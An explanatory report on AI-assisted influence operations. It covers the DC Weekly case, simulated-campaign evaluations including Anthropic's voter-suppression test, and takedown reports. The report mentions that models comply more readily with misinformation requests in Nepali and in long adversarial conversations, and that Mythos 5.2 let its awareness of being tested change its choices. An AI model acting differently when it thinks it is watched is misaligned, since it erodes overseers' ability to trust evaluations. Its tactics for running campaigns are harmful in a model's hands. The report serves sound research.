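Laboratory studies use texts that researchers requested. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) instead examines what a real Russian influence operation published before and after it adopted a language model. The operation ran DC Weekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet with invented journalists. The BBC and researchers at Clemson University exposed the site in December 2023.

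Most of the site's articles served to make it look like a normal outlet, so that the operators could plant more than a dozen invented stories there, mainly about Ukrainian corruption. One claimed that President Zelenskyy had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people on social media repeated it, including members of the US Congress.

Until 20 September 2023, the site copied articles almost word for word from other outlets, mainly the American site The Gateway Pundit and RT, and replaced the source's name with its own. From that date the wording was new, but the facts, quotations and images still matched stories published elsewhere on the same day. The operators also failed to delete some of the model's notes, including one that read, "This article has been generated using OpenAI's GPT-3 language model." Other notes described the slant the operators wanted, such as favouring Republicans,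 or scored source articles for importance, presumably so that the operators could choose what to rewrite.

Wack and colleagues downloaded the site's archive before the exposure and analysed 22,889 articles from April to November 2023.

| Measure | Before AI | After AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Articles per day, relative to the busier months before AI | 1 | 2.4 |
| Average topic entropy | 0.29 | 0.45 |
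| Score for mentioning guns | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| Score for mentioning crime | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| Score for US domestic news | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| Score for international news | 0.70 | 0.83 |

The increase in output is a cautious estimate because the researchers excluded the two months before the switch, when the site had slowed down. Including them would have exaggerated the gain. The last four rows compare June with October and give a language model's average confidence, from 0 to 1, that an article fits the description. Hamas's attack on Israel on 7 October could explain some of the shift, but the rise in coverage of guns and crime remained large after the researchers controlled for mentions of Israel and Ukraine.

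The rise in average entropy shows that individual articles mixed more topics. Software estimated how much of each article belonged to each of 28 topics, and the researchers calculated H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of topic i. An article about a single topic scores 0, and one split evenly between two topics scores about 0.69. Wack and colleagues take the rise as evidence that the site covered more subjects, but they averaged the scores of individual articles, so a site with one article on each of 28 topics would score 0. The change in sources is better evidence that the site broadened. With a model to translate and add the slant, the operators could draw on Fox News and on Russian-language state media.

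To compare quality, the researchers showed ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period to a balanced sample of American adults and analyzed responses from 880 of them. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how credible they found the website and how much they agreed with each article's main claim. The agreement question largely follows *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024), an experiment on GPT-3 propaganda.

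Average credibility differed by only about 0.01 between the two periods, on a scale from 0 to 1. Articles from both periods raised agreement well above that of people who had not read them. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant. The survey therefore doesn't prove that the two sets were equally persuasive, though a large loss of quality seems unlikely.

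This is rare evidence because it combines a real operator, a known date of adoption, a nearly complete archive and a test of the actual articles on readers. It also shows that without AI, the operators copied articles, mostly by partisan journalists at other outlets. The survey therefore compares GPT-3's writing with those journalists' work rather than with the work of writers the operation had hired. A team that already employed good writers might gain less from AI than DC Weekly did.

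Wack and colleagues can't rule out that other things changed inside the operation at the same time, such as its staff or budget. They also don't know what the articles cost to produce or how many people visited the site. The survey doesn't measure visits, because the researchers chose who read the articles. The yacht story spread widely, but it was a planted story, and the study doesn't establish that better or more numerous background articles helped it. The survey couldn't test this because participants judged individual articles, not a site with thousands of them.

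### When nearly every model passes

If GPT-3 was good enough for DC Weekly in 2023, a higher quality score in 2026 may be a poor guide to what an operator could achieve. Scores also can't predict differences between models that score the same. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) collected 2,318 judgements of news texts from six models, on a scale from certainly machine to certainly human. All six models averaged between 0.44 and 0.55, with no significant difference between GPT-4o and downloadable models that are probably a small fraction of its size. Only about 2% of the texts were human-written, so the study is weak evidence that AI text matches human text, but it is reasonable evidence that readers judge these models' texts alike.

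Other research mostly supports this. In the review *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), 17 of 30 studies of AI-generated content did not establish with confidence that people could detect it better than chance. But this saturation applies to ordinary readers. According to the research summary in *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), people who use language models for writing every day recognise AI-generated non-fiction with high accuracy. Classifiers trained for *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2025) separated AI from human social media replies 70–80% of the time, even after the researchers had tuned nine models to sound more human. A score based on detection by expert readers or software could therefore still distinguish between models. It would be better evidence of whether investigators might notice the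 port firm's accounts than of whether residents would believe them.

The strongest objection to the saturation argument is that many models write worse in other languages than in English. In Macko's test of 16 downloadable models, the average score for acceptable language was 0.83 in English, 0.62 in German and 0.36 in Estonian. About a third of the texts in languages other than English and German contained stray or garbled material. If the port country's language has few speakers, many models would fail to write acceptable text for the firm.

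However, this gap is closing. Averaged across all ten languages, Gemma 3 27B scored 0.93 and Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.90, while Gemma 2 27B, one generation older, scored 0.18. The graders were also language models, which may be unreliable in Estonian. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) tested human judges instead. They expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail to pass as human when 36 Finns questioned it and a person in Finnish, but only 47% of the judges' final answers identified the model correctly, while 44% were wrong and the rest were undecided. Judges did worst when they relied on language, because they took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human. With only 36 judges, the test could have missed a moderate ability to spot the model, but it suggests that clumsy language no longer gives the best models away in Finnish.

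Many languages have far less written material online than Finnish. Schroeder and colleagues think that weak performance in some African languages may limit automated campaigns and make false personas easier to spot, although they don't consider it a reliable barrier. An operator can hire a local speaker to correct the text. Refusals may also offer less protection in these languages. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) reports that Llama 3.3 carried out more than 97% of requests for misinformation in Nepali, and that both models tested complied least in English.

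Language models can also help an operation produce more text for less money. Williams and colleagues estimated that ten short articles a day would cost about $4,500 a month from a commercial content service, $0.30 from Gemini and $9 from Llama 3 on rented hardware. At the content service's price of $15 per article, the port firm would save about $6,000 on 400 articles. It would still have to pay for twelve websites and 300 accounts, so the saving may be a small part of its budget. The one-person operation in Bangladesh may never have been able to afford paid writers.

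These savings can matter a great deal to an operator, but they hardly depend on which model scores highest for quality, because any model that writes well enough provides them. In English, that now includes models that cost almost nothing to run. Quality tests are still useful for identifying models that write well enough in a particular language and type of text. If a downloadable model became the first to write convincing local news in the port country's language, the firm could do something new, even if that model's English score was no higher than last year's.

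## Tests in which a model runs a simulated campaign

The port firm also has to run its 300 accounts, which includes replacing any that a platform removes and noticing which messages get a response. AI developers and academics now test whether a model can do this work by having it run a whole operation on a simulated platform.

The tester gives the model a goal and software tools that imitate a social media service, such as tools for creating an account, posting and counting views. The model chooses an action, the simulation returns the result, and the model chooses again. This cycle may cover several weeks of simulated time. The simulation can also hinder the campaign by banning accounts or having simulated users argue back.

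Some testers grade the run with a checklist of things a competent operation would do. A checklist is easy to apply, but it adds up steps whose effects multiply in a real operation. Suppose the port firm's model meets nine of ten items, including believable personas, regular posting and a change of message after poor results, but fails to get posts in front of anyone outside its own accounts. It would score 90% even though no resident had read its posts about the lease.

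Other testers measure how much simulated users' beliefs change. This is closer to what the firm wants, but the tester has to decide how a simulated user reacts to a message, and that decision can determine the result before the test runs.

### Anthropic's influence campaign evaluation

Anthropic introduced a checklist test in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and has repeated it for later models. (A system card is a developer's report on how it tested a model before release.) In one scenario, the model runs a campaign to lower turnout and enthusiasm for a candidate by astroturfing, which means passing off organised activity as the views of ordinary people. In the other, it looks for divisions between demographic groups and inflames them with emotional messages. According to *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, a summary of the test, the simulated platforms include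 moderation and opposition from other users.

Anthropic graded the runs against 70 success criteria. To measure ability separately from willingness, it used a helpful-only version of the model, which was not trained to refuse harmful requests. The helpful-only Mythos Preview scored 59.5% and 42.1% on the two scenarios, while the fully trained model scored close to zero. The persuasion scores that Dementaviciute and colleagues compared do not separate ability from refusal in this way.

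Anthropic updated the method when it tested Claude Opus 5, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, describes the newer version. The model can create or acquire accounts, post on several simulated platforms and track its results, while the environment bans accounts and limits how fast the model can act. Each scenario has three difficulty levels, which differ in the number of personas, the platforms involved and the length of the campaign. Anthropic runs each level eight times, for a total of 48 runs per model, and publishes the median score at the hardest level.

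| Helpful-only model | Voter suppression (out of 32) | Domestic polarisation (out of 32) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 29.5 | 28.5 |

These scores can't be compared with the April percentages because the method changed in between. Among these models, Mythos 5.1 is clearly ahead, by at least 5.5 points on voter suppression and 2.5 on polarisation. The half-point gap between Mythos 5 and Opus 5 on voter suppression is probably not meaningful, since each figure is the median of only eight runs and Anthropic does not publish the spread.

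Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, ranks it above Opus 5 and slightly below Mythos 5.1. The card for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, also has a section on influence campaigns, according to Mowshowitz's review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

A model may also notice that it is in a simulated test, and this problem is more pressing with the 5.2 models. In Anthropic's audits of general behaviour, which are separate from the campaign test, an AI judge concluded that Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1 (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). Anthropic says little about how this awareness changes behaviour, as cheema points out. In a campaign test, it could raise or lower the score. A model that knows the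 users aren't real might take risks that would expose a real operation, or it might guess what the graders want and do better than it would on a live platform.

The fully trained versions of the models in the table refused both scenarios. These refusals offer only limited reassurance, because both scenarios openly violate Anthropic's rules and are therefore among the easiest requests to recognise. On a separate set of harmful election requests, Anthropic found that the trained Mythos 5.1 responded harmlessly to 99.67% of single messages but appropriately in only 90% of longer adversarial conversations. Anthropic also reports that Opus 5.5 did worse than Opus 5 in longer conversations about influence operations. The port firm's request would look like ordinary marketing for much of the campaign, so it resembles these longer conversations more than it resembles an order to suppress votes.

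### The two tiers and an inconclusive result

Anthropic uses the campaign test to decide whether a model has reached one of two tiers of harmful manipulation risk. It defines the tiers in its Frontier Compliance Framework, which covers how it complies with the EU Code and California law.

A Tier 1 model can automate more than half of the infrastructure steps of a campaign that would normally need several sophisticated actors. A Tier 2 model can run a deceptive operation from start to finish, with systematic targeting and less than 10% human oversight. It must also be able to build relationships by itself, exploit people's trust and change their beliefs over a long period without their noticing.

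The percentages look more exact than they are. If the port operation has 20 infrastructure steps and a model automates 11 of them, it passes the Tier 1 threshold of 50%. But if those 11 are quick jobs such as writing account biographies, and the other nine take up most of the staff's week, the firm saves little time. Splitting one step into two could also move a model across the 50% threshold.

Anthropic reports that the helpful-only Mythos 5.1 scored within the range it associates with Tier 2, but Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive.

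One reason is that the test appears saturated, meaning that the model scores too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish it from a stronger one. In the voter suppression scenario, the median score across eight runs was 29.5 out of 32, so a much better model could raise the median by only 2.5 points.

Saturation alone is an odd reason for doubt, because a model that scores near the maximum has shown at least the ability that the test measures. The argument works only if a full score falls short of Tier 2. It probably does, since a model could earn a high campaign execution score by managing accounts and schedules well without gaining anyone's trust.

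Anthropic's stronger reason is that Tier 2 depends partly on effects on real people, such as whether someone comes to trust the model or still holds a changed belief later. In the test, Claude simulates the targeted users. These simulated users may react differently from voters, particularly because the same family of models writes the messages and plays the audience.

Anthropic relied on the simulation more readily when the score was lower. In the summary of an earlier system card, it described the helpful-only Opus 5 as "well below the capability needed to run an autonomous operation". Treating low scores as stronger evidence than high ones is reasonable if the simulation is easier than reality, because a model that fails in an easier environment will probably fail in a harder one, while a pass proves less. If Claude's simulated users are more suspicious than real ones, or the simulated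 bans are harsher than a real platform's, a low score could be falsely reassuring.

The scores behind the two verdicts are also close. Opus 5, with 26.0 points on polarisation in the table, counts as well below the capability, while Mythos 5.1, with 28.5, counts as within the Tier 2 range. Anthropic doesn't state the cut-off when it reports these scores, so outsiders can't tell whether the last few points are much harder to earn or the labels are loosely applied.

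"Inconclusive" here means Anthropic has not ruled out Tier 2. It released the model while continuing to strengthen its safeguards and developing a more realistic evaluation.

### Three strategies in a network of 1,000 users

Most academic simulations instead hold the model fixed and examine how an operation affects its audience. *Execution and assessment of agentic influence operations in simulated social networks* (Buitrago López, Montoro Aguilera and colleagues, May 2026) compares three strategies in a network of 1,000 simulated users. Each user has a name, age, occupation and interests, and sees posts and replies from the accounts it follows. Fixed rules and probabilities determine when a user reads, posts or shares, and a language model only writes the text.

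The operation controls between 4% and 45% of the accounts, and a set of runs at 0% shows what happens without it. The researchers ran every setting five times.

| Strategy | Topic | Reach | Change in belief |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Introduce a new narrative | Immigration | Low and variable with few accounts, above 80% with 30% of accounts | Agreement rises only when the operation controls a large share of accounts |
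| Amplify the dominant narrative | China, Europe and the United States | Mostly above 80% at every setting | Small gains over the runs without an operation |
| Reply to posts that support the dominant narrative | The war in Ukraine | Above 90% in four of five runs with 4% of accounts | Agreement with the original narrative falls at every setting |

Even in the runs without an operation, agreement with the immigration narrative fell and agreement with the dominant narratives on the other two topics rose. A tester who looked only at the amplification runs would have credited the operation with a rise that mostly happened without it.

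Replying looks like the best strategy, but each strategy was tested on a different topic. Replying was tested on the war in Ukraine, which may just be a subject on which simulated opinions change easily. Buitrago López and colleagues acknowledge this and don't claim that the ranking would hold elsewhere.

The reach figures also depend on assumptions. A user counts as reached after reading a single message from the operation, and the network has no moderation or recommendation system. The share of hostile accounts is also high. If the port country has 300,000 social media users, the firm's 300 accounts make up 0.1% of them, and the smallest share in the study is 40 times that.

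To measure beliefs, the researchers give a language model a user's profile and the posts the user has read so far, then ask it five questions about whether the narrative is true, once before the operation and four times during it. They point out that this assumes no fixed rule for how opinions change, but it does rely on the model to predict how such a person would answer after reading those posts. If the model's answers shift towards whatever appears in its prompt, a strategy that attaches a rebuttal to every supportive post will appear to work well, whether or not people would respond in the same way.

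The formal measure of belief change has a further weakness. The five answers form a list of numbers, which the researchers normalise and compare using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ / mᵢ), where mᵢ = (pᵢ + qᵢ) / 2

Here P is the list of a user's answers before the operation, and Q is the list afterwards. If normalising means dividing each list by its total, the divergence can be zero even when belief has changed a lot. For example, if a user's five answers all rise from 0.4 to 0.8, the user believes the narrative twice as strongly, but both lists become 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2. The divergence also doesn't distinguish users who were persuaded from users who were put off. The results in the table are more reliable because they rest on average belief values, which the researchers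 report separately.

### IO Factory and its rule for changing beliefs

*IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these simulations, with 1,000 AI operators among 10,000 simulated civilians. An AI manager, which never posts, reads summaries of the campaign's progress and sends guidance to the operators. The operation moves through ten phases, from studying the population to amplifying messages and evaluating the results. The main runs used Gemma 4 31B, a downloadable model.

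One operation tried to increase both trust in Russia and support for eating insects. Another tried to reduce trust in public institutions. The researchers ran each operation 13 times and paired every run with a baseline that had the same civilians and platform but no operators or manager. Their outcome measure, directional lift, is how much further the average belief moved towards the campaign's goal than in the baseline. On a scale from 0 to 10, the lift was 0.130 for trust in Russia, 0.132 for eating insects and 0.336 for distrust of institutions.

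Unlike the network of 1,000 users, IO Factory has an explicit rule for how beliefs change. Each time a civilian encounters a post that enters the measurement, the simulator calculates:

change in belief = p × τ × u × r × λ × d × γ

| Factor | Meaning | Where it comes from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| p | How persuasive the post is | AI judge |
| d | Which way the post pushes | AI judge |
| γ | How confident the judge is | AI judge |
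| τ | How much this civilian trusts the source | Simulator |
| u | How readily this civilian changes their mind | Simulator |
| r | A weight that shrinks when the civilian sees the same post again | Simulator |
| λ | How fast beliefs on this topic change | Simulator |

In an invented example, a civilian with τ = 0.5 and u = 1 reads a post against the port lease with p = 0.6 and γ = 0.8. The civilian is seeing the post for the first time, so r = 1, and the researchers have set λ to 0.1. The civilian's support for the lease falls by 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.024 points. If the repetition weight halves each time, seeing the post again lowers support by another 0.012 points.

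This rule almost entirely determines the direction of the results. Assuming that trust and the other weights are never negative, a post can move a civilian only in the direction it argues for, or not at all. A clumsy attack on the lease, for example, cannot increase support for it by annoying people. The rule also has no term for forgetting, so a change lasts until an opposing post reverses it. If civilians see posts from 1,000 operators in favour of trusting Russia, average trust will rise unless the operation provokes enough opposing posts.

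All three lifts were statistically significant, with p-values below 0.001. But those tests compare pairs of simulation runs, so they show that the simulator gives consistent results, not that people would respond. With 13 pairs, a p-value that low requires nearly every pair to change in the same direction, which this rule makes likely.

The size of the lift also depends partly on the setting λ, and doubling λ would roughly double the lift. Each topic has its own λ, which affects comparisons between topics. The larger effect on institutions could be due entirely to the number of belief updates, so it does not show that people give up trust in institutions more easily than they come to trust Russia. In the operation on institutions, each civilian had about 60 measured exposures, and 90.4% of them changed the civilian's belief. For trust in Russia, the figures were about 50 exposures and 33.5%,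 or about a third as many updates.

Other results depend less on the rule, though they still depend on how the simulated feeds work and how Gemma plays an ordinary user. In both operations, about 49% of civilians had at least one recorded interaction with an operator. By the end of the institutions runs, 42.6% of civilians' measured posts were about public institutions, compared with 2.9% about trusting Russia and 1.0% about eating insects in the runs on those topics. The Russia and insect campaigns produced almost the same lift, even though civilians discussed trusting Russia about three times as much as eating insects. An investigator who judged these two campaigns by the volume of public discussion would have ranked them wrongly, at least in this simulation.

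The researchers' TechLetters blog post *We ran the first fully autonomous end-to-end information operation* says that AI systems "can now operate the whole information campaign". In the paper, Olejnik and colleagues write that the results "do not estimate real-world persuasion or operational effectiveness". The two statements are compatible. The models carried out every phase without a person approving individual actions, and it was not clear before that a downloadable model could do this. The paper is right to leave open whether such an operation would work on people.

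### What calibration would require

Campaign tests measure differences between models that single-text scores miss. Most models now score about the same on the quality of their English text, but Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5.1 scored 11 points apart out of 32 on voter suppression in Anthropic's test. Running an operation takes planning, recovery from setbacks and consistency over weeks, and newer models appear to be improving at these faster than at writing a believable post. An operator might also save the most labour on these tasks. The port firm can already get 400 articles cheaply, but it would need several employees to run 300 accounts for three months.

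Only Anthropic's test provides much evidence about differences between models. In the network of 1,000 users, fixed workflows direct the hostile accounts, so a more capable model would mainly change the wording of their posts. The IO Factory team also ran other models, including GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.6, but TechLetters reports only that the system works with them and that GLM-5.2's narratives varied in interesting ways. Neither project shows that a better model produces more lift.

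To turn any of these scores into a forecast, testers would have to calibrate the simulation by adjusting it until it reproduces what happens on real platforms. They would need at least three kinds of data. Platforms have data on how long fake accounts survive before removal, which would show whether the simulated bans are realistic. Records of past operations could show whether the simulation gives those operations roughly the audience they actually had. Experiments on people could show how much a message changes beliefs, so that testers could estimate λ instead of guessing it.

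IO Factory's belief scales have no fixed meaning, because nothing ties a point on them to a point on a survey. In the simulation, about 50 measured exposures per civilian moved trust in Russia by the equivalent of 1.3 points out of 100, which could stand for a large real effect or for none. In the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, one AI-written message moved support by almost 10 points out of 100. This doesn't show that the simulation underestimates persuasion, because the participants in the experiment had to read the message and it concerned little-debated policies.

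Errors at different steps also multiply. If simulated accounts survive twice as long as real ones would, reach ten times as many readers, and are three times as likely to persuade each reader, the simulation overstates the total effect by a factor of 60. Buitrago López and colleagues and Olejnik and colleagues both call for comparison with real-world data, but it would be hard to justify running a covert operation on a live platform to collect that data.

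An uncalibrated test might still rank models correctly, because an error that inflates every model's score by the same factor leaves their order unchanged. A developer could then use the test to check whether its new model is more capable than its last one. The ranking could be wrong, though, if the simulated platform rewards different skills than real platforms do. A model that copes well with simulated bans could do badly against a real platform that looks for different signs of coordination.

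Real operations can't yet show whether the ranking is correct either. The influence operations that Anthropic disrupted up to August 2026 used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. None used a Mythos-class model, the class that has since received the highest campaign score.

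## What takedown reports show about reach

No laboratory test measures whether real residents would see the port firm's material, so the main evidence on reach comes from takedown reports, in which a company describes an operation it found and removed. OpenAI and Anthropic usually grade the operations they find on the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo, later an investigator at OpenAI, published through the Brookings Institution in 2020.

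### The Breakout Scale

An operation moves up the scale when its content breaks out, meaning it spreads to new communities, new platforms or people with large audiences.

| Category | How far the content has spread | Example from the port operation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One | One community on one platform | The firm's accounts on X like each other's posts |
| Two | Several platforms without a breakout, or several communities on one platform | The posts also appear on Facebook and Telegram, but only the firm's accounts share them |
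| Three | Several communities on several platforms | Fishing clubs on Facebook and student groups on Telegram share the false article |
| Four | Mainstream media | National radio repeats the claim that the harbour will close |
| Five | Celebrities or other prominent people | A famous footballer posts the claim |
| Six | A policy response, another concrete action or a call for violence | The government postpones the vote |

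Operators reached Category Six before language models were useful to them. In May 2016, Russia's Internet Research Agency used two Facebook pages, one hostile to Muslims and one supportive of them, to bring opposing crowds to an Islamic centre in Houston on the same day.

Investigators can apply the scale using public evidence. They need a link to a news article to assign Category Four, but they don't need the outlet's readership figures. The category is therefore a poor measure of reach, the number of real people exposed to the content. An operation can qualify for Category Four if a regional news site publishes one of the port firm's articles and 20 people read it, but may stay in Category Two if 100,000 residents see a post on a single platform. The scale also doesn't measure how long people were exposed, whether they believed what they saw, or how much of the work a model did.

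### Operations reported in 2025 and 2026

The table below combines the nine cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report with a selection from OpenAI. Two OpenAI case studies from 2025 cover Iranian activity, one by a small network around an X account named al-Sarira and the other by a group known as STORM-2035 (OpenAI, 2025). Three more cases come from OpenAI's February 2026 report. The rest come from OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026), *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026), and *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* (October 2026). Details of the October cases come from two news reports, Johnson's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* (2026) and Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026).

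Authentic engagement means views, replies and shares from real people outside the operation. The companies often cannot separate it from fake activity, so the third column gives whatever evidence of an audience they found.

| Operation and source | Content produced | Evidence of an audience | Category |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| al-Sarira, Iran (OpenAI, 2025) | Tweets | 157 followers, single-digit engagement at most on typical tweets | Two (low) |
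| STORM-2035, Iran (OpenAI, 2025) | Tweets from supposed Latinos | 150–350 views per typical tweet, no likes or shares | One |
| Trolling Stone, Argentina (OpenAI, February 2026) | Comments and short articles defending an alleged Russian cult leader | Single-digit engagement on typical posts, some articles on regional news sites | Four (low) |
| No Bell, Africa (OpenAI, February 2026) | Long articles and Facebook posts | One page with about 3,000 followers, articles on African news sites | Four (low) |
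| Fish Food, linked to Rybar (OpenAI, February 2026) | Posts and comments in several languages | From 57 to over 150,000 views for tweets from one batch | Three (top) |
| Data Center Bandwagon and Tech and Tariffs, China (OpenAI, June 2026) | Comments and cartoons | Little or none for most posts | One |
| International Burke Institute, Russia (OpenAI, August 2026) | Posts promoting a supposed expert institute | Few views on typical posts, Telegram channels with 10,000–20,000 followers | Three (low) |
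| Dark Clark, Russia (Johnson, October 2026) | Fake leaks, audio scripts and internal reports | Fact-checks and official denials | Five |
| Bogus Bylines, Iran (Antoniuk, October 2026) | Articles, pitches to editors and comments | Almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, few reactions on social media | Four |
| Central African radio (Anthropic) | Daily scripts, briefings and posts | FM broadcasts, pickup by local news outlets | Four |
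| LKM news sites (Anthropic) | At least 8,913 articles | Little for most articles | Two |
| Malaysian platform (Anthropic) | Fake news site, dossiers, about 1,000 accounts | Millions of views by the operator's own count, unverified | Two |
| Russian state media staff (Anthropic) | Articles, captions and scripts | About 2,000 views for one Telegram post, text used on air | Not rated |
| Iranian propaganda institutions (Anthropic) | Plans, manuals and posts | Sharing by channels aligned with the Revolutionary Guards | Three |
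| Bangladesh (Anthropic) | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories | None found beyond the accounts that posted the videos | Three |
| Iranian opposition in exile (Anthropic) | Private chats, articles with invented speakers | Unconfirmed | Two |
| Kenya (Anthropic) | Batches of 50 tweets | None found | One |
| United Arab Emirates (Anthropic) | Posts for about 300 accounts, UN testimony | Unconfirmed | Three |

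Seven of the 17 rated entries are in the lowest two categories, five are in Category Three and five are higher. The Record reported that none of the operations in OpenAI's first report on the subject, in May 2024, scored above Category Two. This doesn't establish that AI-assisted operations have become more successful, because the table leaves out other cases OpenAI published in 2025, and OpenAI's October 2026 report covers only two operations, both with high ratings. Johnson describes those two as the first high-impact campaigns that OpenAI has reported, but OpenAI had already placed Trolling Stone and No Bell at the low end of Category Four in February.

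The two companies also seem to apply the scale differently. OpenAI describes Category Two as activity on several platforms with no evidence that real people picked up the content or shared it widely. Anthropic used much the same reasoning for the Malaysian platform. But it put the Bangladeshi operation in Category Three despite finding no evidence of an audience beyond the accounts that posted the videos. Under OpenAI's description, that operation belongs in Category Two, and the Emirati one probably does too.

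Anthropic's treatment of broadcasters is also hard to follow. The operators in the Central African Republic and the Iranian opposition movement both used stations run by their own side, but Anthropic put the Central African operation in Category Four and the Iranian one in Category Two. Local news outlets also carried the Central African radio material, which may explain the gap. Still, a difference of one category is weak evidence that one operation reached more people than another.

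Johnson links Dark Clark's Category Five rating to fact-checks and official denials, not to a celebrity who spread the claims. A fact-check proves that a journalist noticed a claim, but not that many other people did. Operators can even seek out fact-checks. In 2024 the Finnish company CheckFirst documented a pro-Russian campaign, Operation Overload, that emailed newsrooms asking them to verify the campaign's own fakes.

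### Where the audiences came from

OpenAI's best evidence on what drives reach comes from a single prompt. In the Fish Food operation, a user had ChatGPT write seven tweets at once, and OpenAI found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. The most viewed tweet got over 150,000 views from an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least viewed got 57 from an account with 827. OpenAI concluded that follower count probably mattered more than the fact that AI wrote the text.

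The most popular tweet had at least 2,600 times as many views as the least popular. Per follower, the gap was only about four to one (roughly 0.25 views versus 0.07). Since the same model wrote all the tweets from the same instructions, a text quality test would probably have given them similar scores, which could not have predicted a difference this large.

Six tweets are a small sample, though, and their wording differed. Some of the followers or views may also be fake. The case shows that AI text can reach a large audience through a popular account, but without a human-written tweet for comparison, we can't tell whether a human writer would have done better.

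The LKM network published plenty of text but had no such audience. It paired each of its roughly 70 news sites with an X account and used more than 250 other accounts to comment. On 11 September 2025, its sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. The network devoted 318 articles to the Congo, and its Congo page was for a time its most popular account, but the followers included fake personas. Anthropic found little observable engagement with most of the content. However, the operators designed the articles to raise the sites' search rankings, and likes and shares would not count readers who arrived through a search engine.

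The operation in the Central African Republic produced far less variety but had a radio station. According to the research project All Eyes on Wagner, whose tip led Anthropic to the case, the Wagner Group created and funded Radio Lengo Songo in 2017. The operators also got their material onto the national broadcaster by offering places on a Russian training programme for journalists in exchange for airtime. Anthropic gives no listener numbers, so we don't know how many people heard the material, but the station had been building its audience for years before anyone there used Claude.

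Anthropic reports that authentic reach was widest where state media distributed the content. Employees and contractors of Russian outlets edited text with Claude, and that text went straight into existing channels. One Telegram post had about 2,000 views, a version of the same story appeared on the news agency RIA Novosti, and other text went out on Russian television or radio. Anthropic could not tell what share of the outlets' output passed through Claude, so crediting the model with the whole audience of RT or Sputnik would be a mistake. Most of that audience would have been there anyway.

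Operators without a station of their own published through other people's outlets. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), OpenAI checked the successes that operators claimed in their internal reports and found that placing stories in established media appeared to reach more people than posting from fake accounts. The Iranian operation behind Bogus Bylines invented seven journalists, whose articles ran from July 2025 to October 2026. One outlet that published the articles had nearly 2 million Facebook followers, Antoniuk reports, but the articles often attracted few comments.

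Dark Clark relied on people even more. Its operators ran a supposed think tank, the Social Research Center, whose Latin American employees apparently did research without knowing that they worked for Russians. The operation also spread fabricated recordings, including one during protests in Bolivia in May 2026 that said the government was about to shut off water to La Paz. The government denied it. The operators who used ChatGPT had it help write scripts for some of the recordings, but they mostly used it to write reports for their superiors.

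In several of these cases, an editor's decision mattered more than anything a laboratory measures. A fluent article is presumably easier to place, and the Iranian operators used ChatGPT to improve their articles and prepare their pitches. But editors' standards can be low, since a Ghanaian news site published a No Bell article that contained a garbled sentence. If the port firm wants to place an article in a regional newspaper, it needs a model that can write well enough to satisfy one busy editor, and many models probably can.

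### Counting AI use without measuring reach

Observatories and platforms publish many figures on how often operators use AI or how much they post. These figures can rise a lot while the audience stays the same. For example, DC Weekly's output jumped after it adopted AI, but that isn't evidence that more people visited the site.

The European External Action Service, the EU's diplomatic service, recorded 505 incidents of foreign information manipulation between November 2023 and November 2024, involving about 38,000 accounts, websites and other channels. A campaign that nobody read can add as much to these totals as one that misled many people. In 2024, the Media Forensics Hub at Clemson University identified 686 X accounts that used language models to reply to political posts, mostly in support of Donald Trump and other Republicans. The accounts had posted more than 130,000 times. This is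 good evidence that someone had automated political replies on a large scale, but it doesn't show how many people read them.

Meta is better placed to measure reach because people read the posts on its own services. In early 2025 it removed 658 Facebook accounts, 14 pages and two Instagram accounts that targeted Romania. About 18,300 accounts followed at least one of the pages, and Meta reported that most of the operation's comments received no authentic engagement. The operators also spent about $177,000 on adverts. Adverts reach people who never follow a page or reply to a comment, so the number of people shown them would measure this operation's reach better than the number of followers.

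Meta also reported that AI-generated content made up less than 1% of the misinformation that its fact-checking partners rated during major elections in 2024. The figure is a share of items, not views, and the AI-generated total includes only items that fact-checkers chose to examine and recognised as AI-generated. It therefore doesn't establish that AI had little influence, though journalists sometimes cite it as evidence of this. Fact-checkers would be especially likely to miss a text-based operation like the port firm's.

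### Do AI-assisted operations mostly fail?

Anthropic states that most of the content it found drew little or no authentic engagement, and the low ratings in the table are consistent with that. But takedown reports are not a random sample of operations, so they can overstate or understate how often AI-assisted operations fail.

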